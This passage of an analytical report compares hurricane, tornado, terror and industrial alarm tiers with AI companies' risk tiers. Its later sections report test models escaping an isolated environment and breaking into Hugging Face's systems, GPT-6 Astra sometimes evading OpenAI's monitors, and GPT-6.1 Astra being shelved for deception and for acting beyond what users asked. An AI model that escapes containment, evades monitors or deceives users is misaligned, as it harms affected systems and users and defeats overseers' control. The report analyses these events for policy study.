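| Sigma | 100 mph (2) | 4 ft (1) | 8 in (1) | 2 | 2 |
| Tau | 120 mph (3) | 8 ft (2) | 8 in (1) | 3 | 3 |
| Omega | 100 mph (2) | 4 ft (1) | 20 in (3) | 2 | 3 |
| Chi | 120 mph (3) | 8 ft (2) | 24 in (4) | 3 | 4 |
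| Rho | 145 mph (4) | 20 ft (5) | 8 in (1) | 4 | 5 |
| Phi | 120 mph (3) | 20 ft (5) | 12 in (2) | 3 | 5 |
| Psi | 120 mph (3) | 4 ft (1) | 31 in (5) | 3 | 5 |
| Nu | 85 mph (1) | 10 ft (4) | 31 in (5) | 1 | 5 |
| Theta | 145 mph (4) | 20 ft (5) | 31 in (5) | 4 | 6 |

Nu has the same combination of ratings as Florence, and Phi has the same combination as Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,800 people in 2005 despite being a Category 3.

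All participants saw the wind speed, surge height and rainfall. Half also saw the Saffir-Simpson category, and the other half saw the new overall category and the rating for each hazard. The experiment therefore tested whether people do better when someone has already interpreted the figures for them, not whether they need to be told about rainfall.

The new scale helped people identify the main hazard. Those who saw it were right for 3.7 storms out of 10 on average, compared with 1.3 for those who saw the Saffir-Simpson category. Both scores are low, and someone who answered "wind" every time would have got 2, so the question itself probably confused people. In some storms two hazards were about equally severe, but the researchers accepted only one answer. More lenient marking doubled the average score across both groups, and people who saw the new scale still did better. However, the new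 scale had an obvious advantage, because people could find the main hazard by looking for the highest rating.

The new scale had a smaller effect on evacuation plans, and the direction varied by storm. For the four storms whose category was at least two higher on the new scale (Phi, Psi, Nu and Theta), people who saw that scale rated their likelihood of leaving at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for people who didn't. The researchers had predicted this increase, but they had predicted no difference for Sigma and Tau, which have the same category on both scales. For those two storms, people who saw the new scale rated their likelihood of leaving lower, at 2.7 compared with 3.1.

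Mol and colleagues suggest that people find an 8-foot surge frightening until a warning labels the storm a Category 2. If so, the ratings reassured people about the milder storms more than they alarmed them about the severe ones, although people who already scored 4.1 could not have scored much higher. Fewer evacuations could be a benefit if the milder storms didn't justify leaving. But Tau's 120 mph winds made it a Category 3 storm, which the official scale associates with devastating damage. Mol and colleagues say the lower willingness to leave for Category 3 storms needs further study.

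The results for other precautions were also mixed:

- People who saw the new scale chose sandbags for slightly more of the four severe storms, 3.24 compared with 3.16. This missed the strict standard that the researchers had set in advance, but they couldn't rule out a meaningful effect either. A second analysis, covering all ten storms, did find that the new scale increased the use of sandbags as the surge and rain ratings rose.
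- The scale made no meaningful difference to window protection in the main test, as the researchers had predicted.
- Adding pictures to the warnings didn't clearly change people's willingness to evacuate.
- People who had been through a hurricane before were less willing to leave, whichever scale they saw.

Mol and colleagues conclude that the new scale leads to better informed and more appropriate decisions. The evidence that decisions were better informed is fairly strong. Whether they were more appropriate is harder to judge, because the researchers measured intentions in imaginary storms and didn't establish who in Home City should have evacuated. The Swiss wind warnings are a reason for caution, since impact wording that seemed to help in imaginary hiking scenarios made no difference in real storms.

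The new scale remains a proposal. WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026), a report from a Louisiana television station, put the extra category in its headline. That could also mislead people used to the wind scale into expecting a Category 6 to have record-breaking winds, but Theta's winds were only Category 4. The experiment can't show whether the extra category is useful, because it compared Theta as a 6 on the new scale only with Theta as a 4 on the old one, not with Theta as a 5 on a new scale that stopped at 5.

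### The case for keeping the wind scale

Mol and colleagues accept that the Saffir-Simpson scale is simple and familiar, and that its categories reflect the damage wind can do. Stewart recommends keeping the scale because it is long established, well known and has proved useful for conveying information about hurricanes, but wants the public to hear more about how fast damage grows. But familiarity can be misleading, as it was among the 94% who said they understood the categories.

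The National Hurricane Center (2012) made a stronger argument when it rejected combined scales. Surge, unlike wind speed, depends on the coast as well as the storm. The same hurricane would produce a much higher surge on Florida's Gulf coast than on its Atlantic coast, so a single number for the whole storm would mislead people on one coast or the other. Each hazard also calls for a different response, and people can't tell from a combined category which hazard threatens them, or whether they should board up their windows or move to higher ground.

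The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale partly meets these objections. Its category can vary from place to place, and the warnings in the experiment gave each hazard its own rating. But if the separate ratings account for most of the benefit, forecasters could publish those without an overall category. Mol and colleagues showed both to everyone who saw the new scale, so we can't tell which of them helped. In a focus group study they cite, many participants said they valued the separate ratings.

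The National Hurricane Center chose to warn about surge separately, introducing flood maps in 2014 and surge warnings in 2017. NOAA's *Did storm surge watches & warnings make a difference?* reports that staff visited areas hit by Hurricanes Florence and Michael in 2018, spoke to local emergency managers, and concluded that the maps and warnings had been accurate and had saved lives. NOAA is the Center's parent agency, so it was assessing its own product, and staff couldn't tell from the visits what would have happened without the maps and warnings.

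The death figures don't show whether the new surge warnings work. Surge caused 11% of direct deaths in the ten years to 2022, down from 49% in the previous fifty years, and nobody died directly from Florence's surge. But a few storms account for most surge deaths. Muller and colleagues found that only 3% of storms caused more than one surge death, so a decade with few such storms would look like a success regardless of the warnings. In 2022, with the new warnings in place, Hurricane Ian's surge killed 41 people in Florida.

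### A Critical rating in one domain

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capabilities. Someone who hears only that Astra is "a Critical model" could make the same mistake as a resident who judges a hurricane's whole danger by its wind category. The rating covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't mean that Astra is unusually good at helping people make biological weapons. For the same reason, a model with a low cyber rating isn't necessarily safe in biology.

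Combining the domains into one overall tier would hide information people need to respond. If OpenAI labeled each model only with its highest rating in any domain, a hospital's IT manager and a health ministry would both see "Critical" for Astra, though only the cyber rating calls for patching servers. Including the domain with the tier, as in "Critical for cyber", adds only two words.

The gaps between AI tiers are harder to explain than those between hurricane categories. Stewart could tell coastal residents that a Category 3 does about 18 times as much damage as a Category 1, because records of storm losses went back more than a century. There is no such record for High and Critical models, so readers can't tell whether Critical is twice or a hundred times as dangerous as High.

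## Do warnings lose value as tiers multiply?

Adding tiers to a warning scale can make it less useful. People may not know which label ranks higher, or may take an ordinary warning less seriously once a stronger one exists, and both problems become more likely as the scale grows. On a scale of any length, forecasters may also use the upper tiers so often that they stop standing out, or raise so many false alarms that people stop trusting the warnings.

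### Can people put the labels in order?

The Storm Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, grades the risk of tornadoes and severe thunderstorms up to three days ahead as Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate or High, from lowest to highest. In *Colorful Language*, Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues (2021) asked 3,006 American adults to rank these words, and only 6.8% gave the official order. That is more than the roughly 0.8% expected from guessing, but three incorrect orders were more common.

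The most common ordering, given by 16.8% of people, was Slight, Marginal, Moderate, Enhanced, High. Swapping Marginal and Slight probably does little harm, since both describe low risks. Swapping Enhanced and Moderate matters more, because Moderate is the second-highest tier and someone who hears it before a dangerous day could reasonably expect an average one.

Until 2014 the scale had only three words: Slight, Moderate and High. Emergency managers wanted finer grades at the lower end, because Slight covered several different probabilities. They also insisted that the Center not change Moderate and High, which they used as thresholds for their own operations. The Center added Marginal below Slight and Enhanced above it. This gave professionals the finer grades they wanted, but by then the forecasts were also reaching the public through television and social media.

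The survey suggests that the two new words cause most of the confusion. Ernst and colleagues list the eight most common orders, which account for 59% of participants, and all eight place Slight below Moderate and Moderate below High. At least 59% of participants therefore ordered the original three words correctly, compared with the 17% we would expect from guessing.

This doesn't prove that five tiers are too many, because five clearer words might have worked. Marginal and Slight mean nearly the same thing in everyday English, and few people would guess that Enhanced is short for "Enhanced Slight". The survey also left out the colours and numbers that the Center attaches to its tiers. It had no "don't know" option, and because the words started in random order, anyone who skipped the question counted as having given a random answer. People probably do better with a real forecast map.

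Colours were a little easier to rank than words. About 12% of people gave the official order, and the most common mistake was putting red above magenta, the Center's top colour. Numbers should make the order obvious. *Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation Using Categorical and Numeric Information* (Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues, 2022) tested public reactions to labels such as "Level 2 of 5". But people can't tell from the numbers how far apart the levels are, as their mistakes about hurricane categories show.

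The Center has kept its five words. FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Center added "Conditional Intensity Groups", which describe how intense the storms could be. These groups separate intensity from likelihood, but they also give the public another set of labels to learn.

OpenAI's two labels are easier to rank when people see them together, but "High" could mislead on its own. More than 60% of people in the survey put High at the top of the scale, and a customer who reads that a model is High for cyber might also assume that nothing ranks above it. OpenAI could prevent this by writing "High, the lower of two tiers".

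### Can a weather service remove a tier?

The National Weather Service generally issues a watch when a serious hazard is possible, a warning when one is imminent or already happening, and an advisory for something less serious. A watch and a warning differ mostly in certainty, while a warning and an advisory differ in severity, so the three don't form a single scale. The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification* proposal describes "advisory" as the least understood term and says people often confuse it with "watch". It suggests keeping only two tiers, one for when people should prepare and one for when they should act.

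The Service decided to drop "Advisory" and "Special Weather Statement", both labels for lesser hazards, from its headlines. Its announcement, *NWS Advances Major Changes to Hazard Messaging Headlines*, said this would happen no earlier than 2024. A later Q&A sheet, *Hazard Simplification Project*, moved the date to no earlier than 2025. The Service's description of the new format, *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language*, gives no date.

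Some smaller changes have gone ahead. WYDaily's *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold* (2024) reports that the Service replaced wind chill watches and warnings with extreme cold watches and warnings in October 2024. The Service has also been adding labels for the worst storms. Weatherboy's *Particularly Dangerous Blizzards & Ice Storms Possible After October 1, 2026* (2026) reports that the Service planned to use the phrase "Particularly Dangerous Situation" for some blizzards and ice storms from October 2026.

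Without the "Advisory" label, people would still get the information behind it. Instead of a winter weather advisory, they would see a headline such as "Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM", which someone planning a drive could use without knowing where an advisory ranks. For their lower tiers, AI companies could similarly state what a model can do and leave out the tier name when nobody outside the company needs it.

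### When a raised level becomes normal

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a terror alert with five levels, rising from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. The alert started at yellow, and the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* counts 17 changes over the next eight years. The government never lowered it to green or blue, and used red only once, for flights from Britain in August 2006.

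The national level stayed at yellow most of the time, although the system is often remembered for false alarms. The whole country spent only about three months at orange, and the last of those alerts ended in January 2004. After that, the government raised the level only for particular industries, such as finance, public transport and aviation. Yellow officially meant an "elevated" risk, but after several years at yellow people had no lower level to compare it with.

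In 2009 a task force reviewed the colour-coded system and reported its conclusions to the Homeland Security Advisory Council. The council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that the colours had worked reasonably well for first responders, who used them to decide how to respond, but had done a poor job of giving the public useful and credible information.

The task force split evenly on whether to keep colours or any other grades. If the government did keep them, members wanted three levels instead of five. Most of their other advice had nothing to do with the number of levels:

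- The government should direct alerts at the places or industries under threat, and describe the threat in as much detail as security allowed.
- Each public alert should come with steps that people could take.
- Officials who wanted to keep the level raised should have to justify it, because the system had no reliable way of coming back down.

Other reviewers made similar complaints. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* lists vague warnings, a lack of specific protective measures and the cost of changing the level as problems. The Heritage Foundation argues that the public saw little or no difference in meaning between yellow and orange. Thomas and Ryan (2011), in *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*, quote the task force as saying that the system had "suffered from a lack of credibility and clarity".

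In 2011 the US government replaced its five colour-coded threat levels with two alerts, one for elevated threats and one for imminent threats. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security added a third type of message, a Bulletin about the continuing threat from terrorism. One Bulletin, issued in November 2017, was due to last six months. The government evidently still wanted a way to say that the danger was higher than normal but not specific, which was roughly what yellow had meant.

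It is hard to tell whether cutting the tiers helped. The task force relied on its members' experience and on expert advice, not on tests of how the public responded. The government also changed several things at once, so even a clear improvement might have come from more specific warnings rather than from fewer tiers. A system that issues alerts only for specific threats can also seem too quiet. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) criticised the Department for issuing no alert by the second day of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, when retaliation seemed possible.

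### How often should the top tier appear?

Engineers who design control rooms for chemical plants and refineries have numerical guidelines for how many alarms should get each priority level. According to *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, an article by the safety consultancy exida, about 5% of alarms should have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, traces the first widely used benchmarks for alarms to a 1999 guide by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. EEMUA published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in November 2024.

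In practice, plants use high priority much more often than the industry standard allows. Hills found that one company's alarm records had five to six times the permitted share, which would be 25–30% of alarms if the limit was 5%. Hills notes that this stresses operators by making them respond faster than many of the alarms require.

The share of alarms that engineers make high priority can also differ from the share that operators hear. Suppose engineers set up 400 alarms and give 20 of them (5%) high priority. Each alarm sounds once a week, except for one high-priority alarm with a faulty sensor, which sounds 200 times. About 37% of the alarms operators hear are then high priority. AI companies could make the same mistake by setting a threshold that looks demanding but that most new models soon reach, as leading models already have with thresholds for weapons.

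The alarm guideline shows that the problem can arise with only three tiers, but it is a rule of thumb and doesn't establish that operators start missing emergencies at 6% or 10%.

### Does a top tier weaken the ordinary warning?

The National Weather Service issues tornado warnings at three levels. The basic warning has no damage tag, and forecasters can add "considerable" or "catastrophic" when they expect more destruction. A warning with the catastrophic tag is called a tornado emergency. Forecasters had used that phrase informally since 1999, and the Service formally introduced it at 46 offices in 2014.

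*Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues, 2025) examined all 89 emergencies issued under this system from 2014 to 2023, which made up less than 1% of tornado warnings. Only 3% of the emergencies involved no tornado, compared with 69% of all tornado warnings. About 70% were for tornadoes rated EF-3 or above, which can destroy well-built structures. Tornadoes that strong made up less than 2.5% of all tornadoes but caused 76.5% of tornado deaths.

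Stronger wording seems to affect what people intend to do. In *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings on Shelter in Place Decisions*, Casteel (2017) reports that warnings with more specific text about the likely damage led to more decisions to shelter than standard warnings did. In *Temporal discounting of tornado shelter-seeking intentions amidst standard and impact-based weather alerts*, Gelino and Reed (2020) asked people how likely they were to take shelter immediately if the tornado was still some time away. As the delay grew, intentions to shelter fell least among people whose warning described the damage.

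Othling (2026), in *Assessing public perception and response to tornado emergencies in the southeastern U.S.*, showed 301 adults in four southern states the phone alerts for ordinary tornado warnings and for tornado emergencies. Participants found the emergency alerts more urgent and more likely to make them shelter immediately. But only 16.6% could accurately define a tornado emergency, compared with 52.2% for a tornado warning, though nearly all were confident that they understood the terms. People can evidently respond to alarming words without knowing what the tier means. Everyone saw both alerts, which may have exaggerated the effect, as in the UK experiment with coloured wind warnings.

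In *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) ran two surveys in tornado-prone parts of the United States, randomly assigning each person a warning with a certain level of projected damage. At first, more severe warnings made people more likely to say they would protect themselves. Beyond a certain point, the share who would act stopped rising, but fewer people planned to shelter where they were and more planned to leave home for somewhere they thought was safer.

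Leaving can be sensible for someone in a mobile home, which gives little protection, but someone who leaves a solid house could be caught by the tornado in a car. The strongest warnings therefore had an effect, but the wrong one for many people. A top tier needs its own instructions if the right response differs from what frightened people are likely to do.

None of this establishes that people ignore ordinary warnings because emergencies exist, though Wolff and colleagues raise that possibility and suggest further research. Anyone who waited for a tornado emergency before sheltering would be unprepared for most deadly tornadoes. Only 18% of fatal tornadoes came with an emergency, although the figure was 60% for those that killed ten or more people.

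Suppose that half of all tornado deaths occur in tornadoes for which forecasters declare an emergency, and that the stronger wording raises the share of people who shelter from those tornadoes by 10 percentage points. If sheltering is equally protective in every tornado, a 10-point fall in the share who shelter after ordinary warnings would cancel the benefit. If emergencies covered only a fifth of deaths, a fall of 2.5 points would be enough. If forecasters often fail to identify the deadliest storms, even slight discounting of ordinary warnings could therefore cancel much or all of the benefit.

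Researchers could test whether adding a higher tier weakens ordinary warnings by giving two groups the same warning and telling only one group that a higher emergency tier exists. The closest evidence so far is that people were less willing to evacuate for two milder storms under the new hurricane scale, but the extra category at the top may not have contributed to that.

Tornado emergencies could also become too common. Forecasters issued more of them over the decade, mostly in the South, and the number of intense tornadoes there explained only about 24% of the yearly variation in emergencies. Official guidance suggests two numerical criteria, one for the storm's rotation on radar and one for the surrounding weather. Wolff and colleagues had both measurements for 75 emergencies, and only two of those met both criteria. The low rate of false alarms suggests that forecasters have used good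 judgement anyway. But if emergencies keep increasing for reasons other than stronger tornadoes, they may no longer stand out.

### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

About seven in ten US tornado warnings are false, yet many people still respond to them, partly because they think the warnings are more accurate than they are. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents within a month of severe weather. When asked how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings had been false in most of these areas.

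People were nevertheless less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms. By the model's estimates, a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

It isn't obvious why the ratio would affect people who don't know it. They may have a vague sense that warnings come to nothing, but not report it when asked about "false alarms". 41% took that term to mean a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, while 35% took it to mean a warning without good cause. The counties may also have differed in some other way that affected behaviour. Trainor and colleagues urge caution and want other researchers to check the result.

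Casualty records provide some support for a false-alarm effect. The economists Simmons and Sutter, whose work Trainor and colleagues discuss, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, even after allowing for differences between the tornadoes. This evidence doesn't depend on people remembering or reporting what they did, but the researchers had to infer from the casualties whether victims had ignored a warning.

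*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found contrary evidence in a 2016 survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people had protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings notice more false alarms and also respond more often.

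Lim and colleagues may have missed a real effect because false alarms were so common across the region. The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning over the previous five years had been false. In a county with few warnings, a ratio of 100% may reflect bad luck, so it is a poor measure of how reliable residents think the forecasters are. The study gives some reason to doubt that raising the ratio from, say, 80% to 90% makes a large difference, but it can't show how people would respond if the ratio were only 20%.

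Forecasters also can't solve the problem by issuing fewer warnings, because they would miss more tornadoes. Lim and colleagues cite another study in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service, and people who trusted it less had weaker intentions to respond.

### Can people tire of accurate warnings?

The clearest evidence of warning fatigue comes from Ukraine, where researchers observed what people did rather than asking them. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts sent through a smartphone app. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, describes how the researchers tracked movement using location data from 17 million mobile devices. They compared movement before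 and after each alert to separate the response to the alert from people's usual routines.

People moved quickly to shelter at first, but the response weakened over time. The researchers considered whether people had found better ways to shelter or had learned which alerts were unreliable, but neither explained the decline. The response was weakest when people had lived under an extended state of emergency. Polyak told USAGM, the US government's international broadcaster, that the decline may have increased civilian casualties by 10% to 15%.

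Fatigue reduced the benefit of the alerts but did not come close to eliminating it. The earlier version estimates that the public's response prevented 35% to 45% of the casualties that would otherwise have occurred, so sending no alerts would have been much worse than sending too many.

### Is the number of tiers to blame?

An air-raid alert is either on or off, so the fatigue in Ukraine can't have come from too many tiers. Industrial control rooms overuse the top of a three-tier scale, and the US terror alert stayed at one of its five colours for years. In each case, warnings lost value because of how often people heard the same message or how long it stayed in force. The evidence is strong for Ukraine, where researchers measured behaviour, but weaker for terror alerts and industrial alarms, where it rests mostly on reviews and professional experience.

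The number of tiers matters more for labels, because each new word can confuse people, as the Storm Prediction Center's two additions did. Designers can reduce this problem with clearer words or numbers, so it isn't a strong reason to reject a tier that somebody needs. Frequent false alarms are a more plausible reason for people to stop responding, but studies disagree about how much they matter. The idea that a top tier weakens the tiers below it is still largely untested.

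Adding a tier can temporarily fix overuse of the top one. If most new AI models reached Critical for cyber, OpenAI could introduce a higher tier to pick out the most dangerous ones. But if models kept improving and the definitions stayed the same, most would eventually reach that tier too, and customers would again see the same rating on almost every new model.

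## Do risk tiers change what the companies themselves do?

Risk tiers have led AI companies to add safeguards and led one to halt part of its work. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could not show that a model was below a threshold. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 because the model might be in the Critical tier for cybersecurity. Both companies still released the models. OpenAI later abandoned another model but did not cite a risk tier among its reasons.

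A tier works as a trigger only if it leads the company to do more than it would have done anyway. Nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done under different rules, so the evidence comes mostly from the timing of their decisions and the reasons they gave.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

To meet the ASL-3 rules on releasing a model, Anthropic built classifiers, which are programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous material. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its policy had pushed it to develop these safeguards. It had wanted the policy to act as an "internal forcing function". Because staff would know that the company could not launch a model without the protections, the work would get priority even as the organisation grew. Anthropic had described ASL-3 in detail in 2023, about 20 months before it needed the safeguards, so its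 engineers had something definite to build.

Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but its account is fairly believable because it lists the policy's failures as well as its successes. Williams and Freund also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken. Still, Anthropic might have built similar filters without the tier. Anthropic notes that some other companies now use filters against biological weapons too. Perhaps they copied Anthropic, or any company with a capable enough model would have wanted them.

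Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before activating ASL-3. This suggests that the company took the rule seriously, since it would not have needed to amend the rule if it had been willing to ignore it. It also suggests that the company could change the rule when full compliance looked difficult or unnecessary.

Anthropic's doubts about the model were enough for it to apply the tier's safeguards itself, but they gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It had originally hoped that crossing a threshold would help it make that case.

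### What OpenAI did about Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not one of those models, but OpenAI was still tightening its security when Astra's test results arrived.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, which it had concluded the night before. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every setting where the model could take actions, including training and testing. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown.

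On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run. Many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue.

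**28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large training run under new safety and security requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release, but said that only a small group of testers would at first get access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, with wider access for defenders to follow.

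On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The release came only 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. The framework requires a halt at Critical only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI listed stricter controls in the same notice that announced the finding. Read literally, the framework would have let OpenAI continue immediately with any work that met those controls, but the engineering took weeks. OpenAI said that raising security across its research had brought "great cost and delays".

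The safeguards probably reduced the danger. When OpenAI tested ways of tricking its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't credit all of the improvement to the Critical rating, because OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February.

OpenAI also warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Companies don't usually make a new product less convenient without a reason, so this is some evidence that the rating had an effect.

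However, OpenAI released Astra knowing that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defends the release on the grounds that the evasion appeared mostly in tests that asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. That may be right, but no tier determined whether to release Astra. The Critical rating made OpenAI strengthen its protections, but OpenAI decided when they were strong enough.

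### Was it the tier or the breach?

The Hugging Face breach and the Critical finding both gave OpenAI reasons to tighten security. News reports sometimes conflated the two, and OpenAI only partly distinguishes them in its own statements.

| Measure | Timing | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the breach | The breach |
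| Two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's | After the breach | Both, on 18 August; the breach, on 1 September |
| Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | In place by 18 August | Both |
| Pause on Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | From 7 August | Possible Critical rating |
| Monitoring of all other Astra work that involves tools | From 7 August | Possible Critical rating |
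| Hold on the largest training run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Stronger protection against cyber misuse | By release on 3 September | Critical rating |
| Restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities | From release on 3 September | Critical rating |

The two-week pause is the measure people are most likely to credit to the wrong cause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at Critical. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it said it had paused the training after the breach to make its systems more secure. The reporter Deepa Seetharaman also attributes the pause to the breach. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives the pause's start and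 end dates, which could show whether it began before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical.

The monitoring rules give clearer evidence that the tier itself changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI already required monitoring when any model as capable as Sol used tools in training or tests. Because Astra might be Critical, the company extended this requirement to all of Astra's other tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

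The breach also exposed a weakness in using tiers to trigger tighter security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The models broke out during a test of their hacking ability. A company that tightens security only after a test reveals a dangerous capability may act too late to make the test itself safe.

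OpenAI later found that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. It had not used these stronger protections in the test. A higher tier for the model might have prompted OpenAI to apply them, but only if staff had assigned that tier before the test.

Anthropic offers a rough comparison. It had also found that its models had breached outside systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic's policy has no cyber tier, so no rule required it to respond as OpenAI did. The contrast is consistent with the tier having made a difference, but the companies also had different models and incidents, and Anthropic may simply have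 had better safeguards.

### An early alert at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level so that it can act before a model reaches that level. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google said that the Pro model had reached the alert threshold for a level that covers help with serious cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the level itself, and released the model. In response to the alert, Google planned to test for cyber capabilities more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

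These steps are much less of a burden than pausing development, and outsiders can't easily check how much faster the work went. But an early alert addresses a problem OpenAI had with Astra. OpenAI decided within days of testing that the model might be Critical, then had to stop work that its security systems weren't ready for. If safeguards take three months to build and models take four to go from the alert to the full threshold, the company has a month to spare. If models take only one month, the company will still have to pause for two.

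### The model OpenAI abandoned

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also attributes the decision to the company's safety standards.

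OpenAI released the model with its highest cyber rating and abandoned a later one because of how it behaved. These decisions are consistent, because a company can manage a dangerous capability by limiting who uses the model and for what. Deception is harder to manage this way, since the company would be relying on its monitors to catch a model that misleads its users.

OpenAI's High and Critical tiers cover weapons, cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement, so a model can be deceptive without reaching either. Someone who followed only the tiers would have had no warning that OpenAI might cancel the release.

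The Critical rating may still have contributed indirectly. Before releasing the original Astra, OpenAI said a model with such strong cyber capabilities needed to meet a very high standard of alignment (behaving as its developers and users intend). If OpenAI applied that standard to GPT-6.1 Astra, the tier helped set the standard that the model failed to meet. Jain doesn't mention this, and OpenAI could also have abandoned the model because customers would not want an assistant that deceives them.

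The decision at least shows that a company doesn't need a tier to give up a major release. By early November, OpenAI's website listed GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company had held back one model without holding back the rest of the series.

### Do companies keep their promises near the top?

A less flattering view is that companies follow their tiers while the requirements are easy to meet, then change the rules as they approach the tiers with burdensome requirements. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is the strongest evidence for this view.

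Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that the new version removed this language and the promise to pause that it implied. Anthropic also turned its plan for security against attacks by states into a recommendation for the whole industry, but it kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

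The rewrite also removed a threshold that models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. That same month, Anthropic described a threshold for automated research as increasingly hard to rule out. We would expect this timing if Anthropic dropped the lower threshold because models were approaching it, but the timing doesn't prove that was the reason.

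Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because the thresholds were ambiguous and the lists of future controls were rigid, but also because governments had moved slowly and some of the safeguards that the higher tiers seemed to require might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND considers its own top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

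Its main argument was that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would continue and take the lead, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models.

The cost-loss model helps explain both sides. Suppose a catastrophe would cost an AI company $1 billion and everyone else $99 billion. If filters that cost $20 million would prevent it, they are worth buying for the company when the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. A long pause that costs $5 billion would never be worth it for the company, even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, but it would be worth it for society as a whole if the chance were above 5%. We should therefore expect companies to be more willing to keep promises about filters than promises about pauses.

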